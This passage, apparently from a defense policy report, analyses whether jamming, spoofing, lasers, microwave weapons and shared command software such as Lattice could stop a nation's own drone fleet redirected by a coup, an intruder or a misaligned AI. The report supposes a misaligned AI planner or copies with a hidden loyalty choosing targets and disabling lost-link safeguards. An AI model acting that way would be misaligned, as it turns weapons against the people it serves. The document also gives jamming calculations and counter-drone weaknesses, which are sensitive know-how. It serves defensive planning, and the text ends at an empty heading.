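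The Federal Aviation Administration responded by closing more of the surrounding airspace to most pilots until late June. Three senior House Democrats blamed the administration for sidestepping a bill that would have trained drone operators and improved communication between the agencies. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, according to Reuters (2026). The laser remained in use, and by September the military had used one to disable three drones along the border, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026).

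In Texas, then, firing at drones in general became easier while pressure grew to avoid firing at friendly ones. That combination makes sense against cartels, but it may be close to the worst one against a redirected fleet. The better the agencies share their flight plans, the more reliably every crew will hold its fire on a drone with an approved plan.

These cases are weak evidence about whether crews would deliberately fire on their own side. According to the public accounts, the people or software that fired had mistaken the target for an enemy. Against a redirected fleet, a crew would have to fire on drones it knew belonged to its own side.

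### The same software on both sides

So far the drones and the defenses have been separate systems that share only a list of friendly drones. In the United States they are starting to share more, which raises the risk of a common-mode failure.

Engineers worry about shared software because one failure can disable every safeguard that runs on it. Suppose three safeguards could each stop an attack, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose all three also run on one piece of software, which has a 1 percent chance of failing or being controlled by the wrong people. The chance of losing all three is then about 1.1 percent, or 11 times as high. A fourth safeguard on the same software would barely change that figure. Adding a local crew that did not use the software would halve it, even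 if the crew failed half the time.

The shared software in the American case is Lattice, made by the defense company Anduril. In March 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Army-led body that coordinates counter-drone work across the government, chose it as the common command platform for the Pentagon and its partner agencies. In its announcement, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), the task force presents Lattice as a fix for systems that could not share data. Lattice will be the common platform for any counter-drone system that agencies buy through the government's marketplace, according to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026).

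Lattice connects sensors and weapons to detect, track, classify and engage drones, and the Army has also picked it for fire control in a mobile air defense program, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. Classification matters most here because it determines which drones a crew sees as friendly.

The first order under the Anduril deal is worth $87 million. The $20 billion in the headlines is a limit on what agencies may buy from Anduril over ten years and commits no money, according to the company's president in Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). Even with a common platform chosen, some units presumably still use the several older command systems listed in the Army's 2023 manual.

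Anduril's software also runs attack drones. In a 2023 Army exercise in Arizona, one soldier used a version named Lattice for Mission Autonomy to direct several uncrewed aircraft that found and destroyed a mock air defense site, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023). In 2024 the Pentagon chose the software to coordinate teams of drones in the Replicator program for tasks including strikes, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Anduril's Barracuda, which comes in a cruise missile version, also relies on it. The Air Force has since selected it for the next phase of its uncrewed combat jet program, according to Prus, in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*.

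The overlap is only partial. LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that the US military has sent to the Middle East, is getting its swarming software from a different company, Shield AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). So a fault or hidden loyalty in Anduril's code would not automatically spread to LUCAS, and a problem in Shield AI's code would not by itself blind the defenses.

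For the drones that do use Lattice, the risk depends largely on whether the two versions share servers, user accounts or updates, which is unclear from the announcements. If the versions run on separate networks, an intruder who took over one would still have to break into the other. Even then, both might contain the same flaw, and a disloyal insider at the supplier might be able to reach both. The same concern would apply to any company in Anduril's position, and none of the public evidence suggests that Anduril has done anything wrong.

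The Pentagon has also put the buying of drones and of counter-drone defenses in one office, that of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, which now includes JIATF-401. In 2026 the office delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to CENTCOM, according to a Pentagon release in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The package also included about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines and cost about $782 million in total. The average was about $31,000 an item, so most of the systems must be small.

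CENTCOM's officers decide how to use the equipment once it arrives, so the head of the buying office could not order either the drones or the defenses to fire. But the arrangement does concentrate influence over which suppliers, standards and updates the drones and the defenses depend on. Command could also become more concentrated later. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, and describes the buying office's work as the new command's foundation. If that commander ran both the attack drones and the counter-drone weapons, one person could redirect the fleet and tell the defenses to stand down.

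### The case that local defenses would survive

One objection is that militaries do not run on a single program. Even if someone took over the shared network, crews could still aim and fire some weapons themselves, and many would have the right and the motive to do so.

Doctrine offers considerable support for this. "Weapons hold," the strictest setting, still permits self-defense. The U.S. Army manual makes protection against drones the job of every soldier, including those in companies with no air defense staff. Units without the right software pass warnings by voice over ordinary radio, and soldiers can use a handheld jammer or a rifle without authorization from a server. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an air base commander with properly delegated authority may run the base's defense independently of the wider network, though within the United States the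 law must also authorize it.

The isolation of the Patriot batteries in 2003, which the Defense Science Board later criticized, would be an advantage here, because a hijacked headquarters could not easily mislead a battery it could barely reach. Separate networks help for the same reason.

But self-defense covers the unit under attack, so a crew at a base may fire at a drone diving on its radar but may have no standing order to fire at one passing overhead on its way to a parliament. Crews working alone also make more mistakes, as the Patriot batteries did, and some of those mistakes could kill people in crewed aircraft. A manual mode is also of little use unless crews practice it, because those who have trained for years with software that finds and classifies every target may do badly when they have to ignore it.

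Counter-drone defenses are also becoming more connected. In June 2026 a U.S. Army announcement described a common data layer for two infantry divisions, built partly on Lattice. If lawful commanders still control a shared network when a fleet is redirected, they can mark a whole type of drone as hostile on every screen at once, which might save most of the 20 minutes in the earlier estimate. If they have lost control, whoever has it can use the same network to show every crew in the country that the drones are friendly. Whether the network helps the defenders therefore depends almost entirely on who controls it, and keeping some defenses outside it would sacrifice little while limiting the damage if commanders lose control.

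### The three test cases

The defenses would probably come to treat one battalion's 300 drones as targets, but late. Nearly everyone else in the military would still be under lawful command, and most small drones would have no transponder to identify them as friendly. But drones launched nine miles from a parliament would arrive in about nine minutes. If all 300 took off together, an order to shoot them down given after 20 minutes would come too late to stop any of them. A standing no-fly zone with a crew on duty would change the outcome more than any improvement to the software.

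One service's 50,000 drones would be harder to reclassify because loyal units might still control many of them. The secretary of defense or a commander with authority over several services would have to declare them hostile, and could make this easier by first ordering every loyal unit in that service to ground its drones. Any of the service's drones still in the air would then be suspect, whatever code it sent. In peacetime a grounding order would do little harm. During a foreign war it could leave troops at the front without drones, so commanders would hesitate to give it. The difficulty also depends on which service's drones have been redirected. The Army leads JIATF-401, signed the Lattice contract and operates much of the ground-based air defense, so whoever redirected its fleet might also control many of the defenses meant to stop it.

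If all 200,000 drones were redirected, the defenses would mostly not treat them as targets. Whoever controlled the national command network could keep the drones marked as friendly, and a head of state could order the defenses to hold their fire. Crews might still shoot at whatever attacked them. To protect anyone else, they would have to disbelieve the friendly markings on their screens and disobey what looked like a valid order, without knowing whether other bases were doing the same. Some probably would, but a few might fire at the wrong aircraft, and many would wait for an explanation.

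## Jamming and false navigation signals

A crew willing to stop its own side's drones still needs a weapon that works on them. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026), a survey from a Norwegian air-defense website, describes radio jammers as the most mature and widely deployed alternative to guns and missiles. A jammer runs on electricity, so it can't run out of ammunition, and it can affect every drone in range at once. But it only deprives drones of information without damaging them, so a drone that doesn't need that information will keep flying.

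### What a jammer attacks

Most small drones use three kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, the video link sends the camera's picture back, and satellite navigation, such as GPS, gives the drone its position. A pilot who loses the control link can no longer steer. A pilot who loses only the video can still send commands but cannot see where the drone is going. Without satellite navigation, a pilot with a clear picture can often steer by the video, but a drone following a stored route gradually drifts off it.

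A jammer has to overpower a signal at the antenna that receives it. The antenna for control and navigation signals is on the drone, but the one for video is beside the pilot, who may be miles away, so a jammer that blocks the pilot's commands may not interrupt the video.

A jammer can overpower a drone's signal or transmit interference that resembles it, which can cause as much confusion with less power. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), by Laichter and Moroziuk, a Ukrainian officer compares the drone's signal to a song. The simplest way to spoil the song is to play something louder, but if the listener can still pick out the words, the officer would play another rapper at the same speed.

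### How strong a jammer has to be

In free space, with nothing in the way, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. The jamming-to-signal ratio compares the strength of the jamming with that of the real signal at the drone's antenna. If the jammer and the controller have equal antennas and use the same channel, the ratio is:

J/S = (P_J / P_C) × (d_C / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_C are the power of the jammer and the controller, and d_J and d_C are their distances from the drone.

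A 10-watt jammer 500 meters from a drone has 10 times the power of a 1-watt controller 5 kilometers from the drone, and is 10 times closer. The jammer's signal is therefore 10 × 10², or 1,000, times as powerful as the controller's when it reaches the drone. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so 1,000 to 1 is 30 decibels.

A well-designed link can cancel that advantage. The transmitter spreads a slow stream of data over a wide band of frequencies, using a code that the receiver also has. The receiver uses the code to compress the signal back into a narrow band, while the jamming stays spread out. This improvement, called processing gain, is roughly the width of the wide band divided by the data rate. A control link that sends 10 kilobits a second over 10 megahertz gains a factor of 1,000, or 30 decibels, which makes the signal as strong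 as the jamming.

The pilot's signal usually has to be stronger than the jammer's when it reaches the drone. If the receiver needs a signal 10 times stronger than the noise, the jammer in this example would break the link from anywhere within about 1.6 kilometers of the drone.

Video is harder to protect because it carries far more data. At 5 megabits a second over the same 10 megahertz, the processing gain is only a factor of 2. The jammer is now about as far from the pilot's antenna as the drone is, so its only advantage is its power, which is about 10 times the drone's. After processing, the jamming is still 5 times stronger than the video signal. A hill between the jammer and the pilot might keep the video usable, as might a directional antenna pointed at the drone.

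Satellite navigation is the weakest of the three because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometers away. By the same free-space calculation, a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometers from a drone produces a signal more than 10,000 times stronger than a GPS satellite's. The receiver's processing gain offsets much of this difference, but often not enough to keep an ordinary civilian receiver working.

### Spoofing and link takeover

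A drone that accepts a spoofed satellite signal calculates a false position. Its autopilot then corrects an error that does not exist and steers the drone off course. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate. A drone with good inertial sensors may also detect that its calculated position has jumped. Spoofing also misleads any nearby aircraft, ship or phone that accepts the same false signals.

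In a link takeover, the defender imitates the drone's pilot rather than the navigation satellites. *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, recounts a Los Angeles Times report that during the 2026 World Cup the FBI took control of drones that flew too close to the stadium in Inglewood, California, and brought them down. This is probably the gentlest way to stop a drone, since nothing explodes or falls on a crowd. It works because many consumer drones send data without encryption and do little to check who is sending commands.

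Militaries have more reason to secure their links, though they do not always succeed. The Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit had, for a time, sent Russian drones a false command that made them disconnect from their pilots and fall. A software update can make a method like this useless overnight.

Stanley objects to takeover on principle, arguing that nobody can keep a security flaw for good purposes only. He wants the authorities to report flaws to manufacturers rather than keep them for stopping drones. He is concerned with civilian drones, but the argument is stronger for a state's own fleet, because a flaw that loyal officers kept secret to stop a redirected fleet would also give an intruder a way to redirect it.

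### How drones in Ukraine became harder to jam

Jamming has had successes in Ukraine. At the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations. More recently, the officer's unit showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps on which Russian drones had begun to avoid the area around its jammer. Such detours use fuel and shorten the drones' range.

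The simplest answer to jamming was the fiber-optic cable, which carries commands and video without a radio link to jam. Russia first used fiber-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region. Ukraine's troops there depended on one supply road, and they lost 25 percent more vehicles than the Russians, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). The drones contributed to that difference, but a single supply road would have been vulnerable to most weapons.

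Estimates of how common fiber-optic drones have become vary widely. In January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst estimated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that they made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Two months later, Norsk Luftvern called them the dominant first-person-view type there, which is hard to reconcile with the analyst's estimate. By September, they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The Guard is one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may not be typical.

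The use of fiber-optic drones is clearly growing. Ukraine's military received 374,000 of them through its central procurement agency in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The maker of one Russian model claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 a month.

The cable's spool weighs more than a kilogram, which makes the drone slower and harder to fly. Ukrainian soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that the fiber still often fails to unwind properly. Most units use these drones at ranges of 15 to 25 kilometers, though Kostiuk and colleagues cite reports of up to 65. Russia has also put cables on the Molniya, a cheap drone that can be built in large numbers. In November 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that these Molniyas were appearing more often in several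 areas and were hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

Other drones keep a radio link but also carry a small computer and camera that take over for the last few hundred meters of an attack, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link. The simplest of these computers follow a high-contrast patch of the image that the pilot has selected. More advanced ones recognize types of object, and the Ukrainian-made Saker Scout can reportedly identify 64 kinds of military target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country. Ukrainian security agents said that AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

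A camera can also replace satellite navigation. The drone works out its position by tracking how the ground moves beneath it or by comparing the view with stored images. If a drone with only inertial sensors drifted by 2 percent of the distance it flew, it would be 300 meters off after 15 kilometers, enough to miss a parliament building. A camera that recognized a river or a road junction on the way could remove most of that error.

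An antenna with several elements can protect satellite navigation by blocking signals from a jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites. In principle, each extra element lets it block one more direction. Russia's Kometa antenna has grown from 4 elements to 8, then 12 and now 16, and Russian guided bombs seem to have become more accurate as a result. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports a study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, whose journalists counted bomb craters in satellite images. Targets are presumably more common outside open fields, and in a 2025 sample, bombs had landed there 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. In a different sector in mid-2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5.

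This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not know where the bombs were aimed and the two landscapes may differ. Accuracy also fell slightly between May and July 2026, which they thought might mean that Ukrainian jamming was catching up. But Kostiuk and colleagues also report that the new antennas have made ordinary navigation jamming largely ineffective and this is pushing Ukraine toward spoofing.

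Jamming has failed to block live drone video even in Kyiv, which has electronic warfare systems throughout the city. In September 2026 Russia released footage of a jet-powered drone hitting a business center there under remote control. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that a second drone, circling at almost three kilometers, relayed the signals. The drones used mesh radios, which pass data from one to the next and can choose among several routes. By the formula, a nearby relay helps because moving the 1-watt transmitter from 5 kilometers away to 3 cuts the jammer's advantage from 1,000:1 to 360:1. A link with 30 decibels of processing gain is then almost three times stronger than the jamming.

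### Jamming a redirected fleet

The drones in a redirected fleet would probably be at least as hard to jam as those in Ukraine, because militaries now buy drones with jamming in mind. In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Daniels also suggests that AI could keep track of targets after a drone loses contact with its operator. Such improvements make the fleet harder for its own country to stop, even as they make it more useful against a foreign enemy.

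The jammers might also be set up to avoid interfering with the fleet. Because jamming can bring down friendly networks, Kostiuk and colleagues recommend coordinating it closely with other units, sometimes down to the platoon, and keeping it off the signals that friendly forces use. This is sensible in a war, but against a redirected fleet, the jammers could end up avoiding exactly the frequencies that the attacking drones need.

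Jamming is more promising if someone steers the fleet centrally and continuously. A commander who wants to send drones after a minister's moving car, or call off the second drone once the first has hit, needs a network. Current swarms seem to depend heavily on one. Ukrainian units usually fly only three to eight drones together, which Kostiuk and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of maintaining communications under jamming. A fleet of thousands that depended on constant contact might be easier to disrupt than its size suggests.

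How much jamming the drones' network disrupts an attack depends on what the planner decided before launch. Suppose 300 drones have 300 possible targets. With a working network, each drone can take a different one. If the network fails and each drone picks at random, on average about 110 targets (37 percent) will have no drone assigned to them, while some of the other 190 will have two or more. The attacker would miss more targets, but those 190 would still face attack. If the planner had stored a separate target in each drone before takeoff, cutting the network would not protect anyone from the first strike.

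The effect of jamming also depends on where the hostile aims are stored. If a misaligned AI plans attacks at headquarters and the drones only carry them out, jamming the network leaves each drone with only its last orders. If every drone carries its own copy of an AI with a secret loyalty, each copy can keep choosing targets alone, though jamming would still make it harder for the copies to cooperate.

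Disrupting the network probably helps most before the drones take off. Drones in storage can't attack until someone or something tells them to launch, so blocking the order may keep them on the ground. But the order may travel through a buried cable, which jammers can't affect, and lawful commanders would have to realize what was happening before the order reached the base. In the battalion case, the first drones would arrive within minutes, so jamming the battalion's headquarters after launch would mainly stop a second wave.

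A network's operator can also switch it off without a jammer. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorized Starlink satellite terminals that Russia had been using to control drones. Russia turned to mesh radios, and by late summer jet-powered drones were a near-constant presence over Kyiv, according to Moroziuk. The delay of several months did not decide the war, but even a short delay could matter in a coup, which might succeed or fail in a few days. Restrictions on American satellite services have since exposed Ukraine's own dependence on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). A satellite company could perhaps cut off a redirected fleet in the same way, unless the fleet used the military's own satellites or the company obeyed whoever had redirected it.

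Speed could also help the attackers. Ukrainian jamming teams often study an unfamiliar signal, try ways to jam it, and share what works. Defenders facing a redirected fleet would have little time for this, although loyal technicians might already know how the drones communicate.

A jammer strong enough to cover a city center could cut off ambulances, phones, and the defenders' own radios and interceptor drones. The law also generally keeps jammers out of private hands. Still, mistaken jamming is easier to undo than a mistaken shot, so a commander unsure about a group of friendly drones might reasonably jam them before being ready to shoot them down.

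### What a drone does when it loses contact

The most awkward cost is that jamming also blocks a lawful recall. Suppose an officer who is still loyal to the government can order the drones home and they would obey. A jammer on the roof of the parliament would stop that order from reaching the nearest drones. The officer should usually send the recall first and jam only the drones that ignore it, but a crew with a minute left may not know whether anyone has tried. (A remote shutdown built into the drones would be a different kind of safeguard, though jamming could block a shutdown command too.)

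After that, the outcome depends on how each drone responds to losing its link. There are three common responses.

| Lost-link behavior | What jamming does to a redirected drone | What happens to a lawful recall | Why a military might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Stops it early, but may leave a live warhead in a street | The drone no longer needs one in the air | An enemy with a jammer could ground and capture the drones |
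| Return | Sends it away, perhaps only until it regains contact | It may get through once the drone leaves the jammed area | An enemy could turn back an attack |
| Carry on with last orders | Does little if the drone already has a target | It cannot get through while the jamming lasts | Commanders could not cancel a mistaken strike |

One drone can switch between these behaviors. DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical returns by default after 60 seconds without contact, according to *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* in its manual. But if the drone is already flying a planned mission, it continues by default, because it has a stealth setting in which losing contact is normal. The manual also notes that many local laws require drones to return. A military drone sold with a lawful peacetime setting may therefore still continue an attack.

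Even a short delay can make the safer settings useless. Suppose a drone has a 60-second timeout and its target sits beside a fixed jammer with a range of 1.5 miles. At 60 miles per hour, the drone would take 90 seconds to cross that distance, so it would turn back 30 seconds before reaching the target. At a Shahed's 115 miles per hour, it would hit the target after 47 seconds, before the timeout expired.

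A drone may also fail to return home if the jammer blocks satellite navigation. According to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a drone usually needs to know its position to fly home, and some models land wherever they are if they don't. A crew that jams both the control link and satellite navigation might therefore bring a drone down in a crowd when it would otherwise have flown away. Jamming only the control link would avoid this, but a drone on a stored route could continue because it doesn't need that link.

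The Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that some Russian drones return to the last place where they had a good signal, then come forward again when the jamming stops. His unit switches its jammer on and off to keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. The crew needs patience and must understand how the drone behaves. This might work on a few redirected drones, but probably not on hundreds that arrive together with different settings.

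A drone's lost-link settings, which determine what it does when it loses contact with its operators, are useful only if whoever redirects the fleet can't change them. An intruder who takes over the live network but not the drones' onboard software couldn't change the settings that the lawful crews chose, so jamming could send many drones home. But a head of state with obedient crews could tell them to select "carry on," and a misaligned AI planner that prepares the missions might select it too.

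A government could reduce the danger by setting drones stored at home to land or return when jammed, and allowing units to change this setting only when they deploy abroad. This would have little downside in peacetime, since there is normally no enemy jammer near a domestic base. But the setting would offer little protection against the government's own commanders if one of them could change it alone, and requiring someone else's approval would slow the fleet's response to a surprise attack from abroad.

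## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and high-power microwaves can disable a drone that keeps following its last orders when jammed. A laser heats one spot on one drone until something breaks, while a high-power microwave weapon disrupts the electronics of every drone in its path. Directed-energy weapons have existed for nearly six decades, but technical and practical shortcomings have kept militaries from deploying them widely, according to *Directed energy weapon developments in counter-UAS defence* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Cheap drones have given militaries a new reason to pursue these weapons.

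### How a laser stops a drone

A high-energy laser fires a narrow beam of infrared or visible light. Tracking software has to hold the beam on one part of a moving drone for several seconds, until the heat ruins a wing, motor or battery. A weaker beam may only blind the drone's camera. Precision is not the main difficulty. British officials say DragonFire, a 50-kilowatt prototype, can hit a one-pound coin a kilometer away, according to *Invisible defender?*, a RAND Europe study by Dee, Fedina and colleagues (2025).

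The main difficulty is time, because a laser can heat only one drone at once. The number of drones it can stop, N, is roughly:

N = R / (v × (t_aim + t_heat))

Here R is the laser's effective range, v is the drones' speed, and the two times are how long the laser takes to aim at each drone and to heat it.

A laser effective out to 2 kilometers has about 67 seconds to engage a group of small drones flying straight at it at 30 meters per second. If it takes 2 seconds to aim at each drone and 5 seconds to burn through, it stops nine before the rest arrive. Faster drones leave it less time. In the table, doubling the laser's power halves the heating time to 2.5 seconds.

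| Drone | Speed | Time within 2 km | Drones stopped | Drones stopped with twice the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | 30 m/s | 67 s | 9 | 14 |
| Shahed-136 | 51 m/s | 39 s | 5 | 8 |
| Quasef | 103 m/s | 19 s | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the laser's power raises the number of small drones stopped from 9 to only 14, because the laser still needs time to aim at each one. The figures in the lower rows are probably too high, since a larger drone may take longer to burn.

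The example also uses one heating time for the whole 2 kilometers. Even a perfectly focused beam makes a spot twice as wide at twice the distance, which spreads the same power over four times the area. A drone that takes 3 seconds to burn at 1 kilometer would therefore take at least 12 seconds at 2 kilometers.

The limit of nine applies only if the drones arrive together. If they arrived ten seconds apart, the same laser could stop them all as long as it had electricity and stayed cool.

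### How a microwave weapon stops several drones

A microwave weapon sends out short bursts of radio energy in a wide beam. The waves pass through a drone's shell and drive electric currents through its circuits, which then malfunction or burn out. The weapon doesn't need to hold its beam on one spot, so it can affect many drones in a single burst.

The strength of the beam at the drone, called power density, is:

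S = P × G / (4π × R²)

S is in watts per square meter, P is the transmitted power, R is the distance to the drone in meters, and G is the antenna's gain, which measures how tightly it concentrates the power. If a drone fails at a certain power density, the weapon's range grows only with the square root of P × G, so doubling the range with the same antenna takes four times the power.

A designer can also extend the range by narrowing the beam. If the antenna concentrates the same power into a beam that covers a quarter of the area at any given distance, the weapon reaches twice as far but catches fewer drones at once. More range therefore requires either a more powerful weapon or giving up some of the wide coverage that makes microwaves attractive.

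Current microwave weapons have limited range and suit the last stage of a defense, according to Airforce Technology. If one had a range of 500 meters, drones flying at 30 meters per second would reach it about 17 seconds after coming into range. That might be enough for several bursts, but it would leave little time to turn the antenna if drones came from all sides.

### Microwave trials

The best-known trial took place at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2025. The American company Epirus tested its microwave weapon, Leonidas, against 61 drones and stopped all of them, according to Epirus (2025). The operators first fired at two groups of three drones approaching from opposite directions. They then disabled one of two neighboring drones while the other flew on, brought one drone down in a chosen safe area, and stopped three drones at different distances. In the final test, one pulse brought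 down 49 drones.

These figures come from Epirus, the maker, which arranged the invitation-only event and did not give the range of any shot in its account. The 49 drones were small quadcopters similar to commercial models, according to Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025). A quadcopter drops almost at once if its motor controls fail, whereas a winged drone might glide some distance with its warhead. The result is good evidence that one pulse can stop many simple drones, but weaker evidence that it can stop a Shahed or a drone built to military standards.

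Epirus expects its newer version to more than double the range. By the formula, that would take at least four times the product of power and gain, unless the company has found a pulse that upsets circuits at a lower power density. Scoles reports that the Army prototype that stopped 12 drones in June 2026 was also based on Leonidas.

The US Air Force's microwave weapon, THOR, reportedly did well against a simulated swarm of hundreds of drones in 2023. It fits in a shipping container, and a crew can reportedly set it up in about three hours. But Dee and colleagues judge that larger microwave weapons are too early in development to deploy at scale.

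### Lasers in combat

Israel has the longest public combat record. In October 2024, its lasers shot down 35 drones launched by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, according to military figures reported in The Jerusalem Post. Israeli forces had shot down close to 1,000 drones on all fronts in the war, nearly all of them with missiles, aircraft and guns. Lasers accounted for about 3.5 percent.

Those lasers were related to Iron Beam, a 100-kilowatt weapon with a planned range of up to about 10 kilometers, made by the state-owned company Rafael. Rafael's chairman has promised that each interception will cost a few shekels. The Defense Ministry declared Iron Beam operational in 2025, but the military made little use of it in the war with Iran in early 2026. In May the air force explained that it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to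 expand Iron Beam use*.

In August, a senior defense official said the military had received only one Iron Beam and could not yet use it in operations (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*). By November, unnamed sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel was making strong progress on more units and would give lasers a larger role by the end of the year. That may well happen, but the gap between the 2025 announcement and the 2026 war is a reason to judge Israel's laser defenses by the number of working weapons rather than by announcements.

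American experience has been more disappointing. In April 2023 an Army official said that a 50-kilowatt laser on the Stryker armored vehicle was performing well (Judson, 2023, *Army short-range air defense laser prototypes take down drones at Yuma*). The Army gave four of these vehicles to an air defense platoon. *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* (Inside Unmanned Systems) reports that their combat test in 2023 and 2024 went badly. It also cites Pettyjohn's finding that all the prototype counter-drone equipment at US bases in the Middle East failed, although it had easily beaten drones in the Army's tests.

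Lasers' delicate optics are part of the problem. An executive at Leonardo DRS, which has put a different laser on a Stryker, told Scoles that engineers had to toughen these weapons without disturbing their optics and power systems.

A newer case suggests that lasers can also stop faster drones. In December 2026, *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?*, a note from the Israeli security institute INSS, relayed a report that a Ukrainian-made laser had shot down a Russian jet-powered drone for the first time. The report cited a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. A year earlier, Dee and colleagues had advised Ukraine not to make directed energy a near-term priority. Their argument was mostly about cost and numbers, so one interception does not refute it, but Ukraine has evidently moved faster than they expected.

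### Weather, power and safety

Rain and cloud scatter a laser beam, and smoke absorbs it. In Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, Brigadier General Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defenses, also lists fog and dust storms among the Iron Beam laser's weaknesses. Microwaves generally pass through fog and cloud better than light does. An attacker can often choose when to strike, so a city that relied only on lasers would have to plan for attacks in bad weather.

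Lasers also need a lot of electricity. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at INSS, told Globes that only 30 percent of the energy becomes laser light. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt beam needs about 333 kilowatts of electricity and produces about 233 kilowatts of waste heat, about as much as 150 household space heaters. Large ships and permanent bases can supply the power and cooling, but Dee and colleagues report that smaller platforms mostly cannot, so a truck has to carry a weaker laser or bring its own generators.

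Five seconds of firing at 333 kilowatts uses less than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs perhaps ten cents. The expensive parts are the optics, cooling, sensors and crew.

People near the target also face risks, because an infrared beam is invisible and its reflection off a drone could injure someone's eyes before they noticed it. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people, as UNIDIR's *Exploring Directed Energy Weapons and the Implications of Their Use* (2023) notes, but the protocol doesn't cover lasers designed to destroy drones. Another UNIDIR analysis, Lopez Conte's *The role of directed energy weapons in counter-drone defence* (2026), considers humanitarian risks as well as operational challenges. A wide microwave beam might also disrupt friendly drones or other nearby electronics. Epirus says in a sales brochure, *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024),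 that software can keep the beam out of zones where people are.

A laser beam that misses or burns through its target keeps going and could endanger aircraft behind it. That risk led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close airspace after the Texas laser shots. After a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the agency found that one laser system posed minimal risk to air traffic, according to *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026), a Department of War release. But a crew in a capital with a busy airport would have far more aircraft behind its targets than a crew in the desert.

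### The US homeland pilot

In October 2026 the Pentagon named the first four weapons for a trial that Congress had ordered at American bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). Three are lasers: AeroVironment's Palletized High-Energy Laser, Kord's Firefly and Boeing's Compact Laser Weapon System. The fourth is Leonidas. JIATF-401 runs the program and is the task force that chose Lattice as the common command software.

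The Firefly's power is 10 kilowatts, a tenth of Iron Beam's. KBR, Kord's parent company, says the Firefly is not a prototype and is proven against drones in Groups 1 to 3, according to FW MAG's *AUSA2026* (2026). This is a strong claim from the seller, since Group 3 includes drones of up to 1,320 pounds.

The trial is due to last a year. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, the task force's director, said in August that the science works for a number of systems but that the military still has to learn how to use them in operations, according to Janes. The Pentagon planned a competition in December at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah to look for more candidates.

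The five pilot sites are Fort Huachuca in Arizona, Fort Bliss in Texas, Naval Base Kitsap in Washington State, Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Selects Five Installations for Directed-Energy C-UAS Pilot*. It makes sense to protect Kitsap's nuclear-armed submarines and Whiteman's B-2 bombers, but none of the five sites is within a few kilometers of Congress or the White House.

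### Against a redirected fleet

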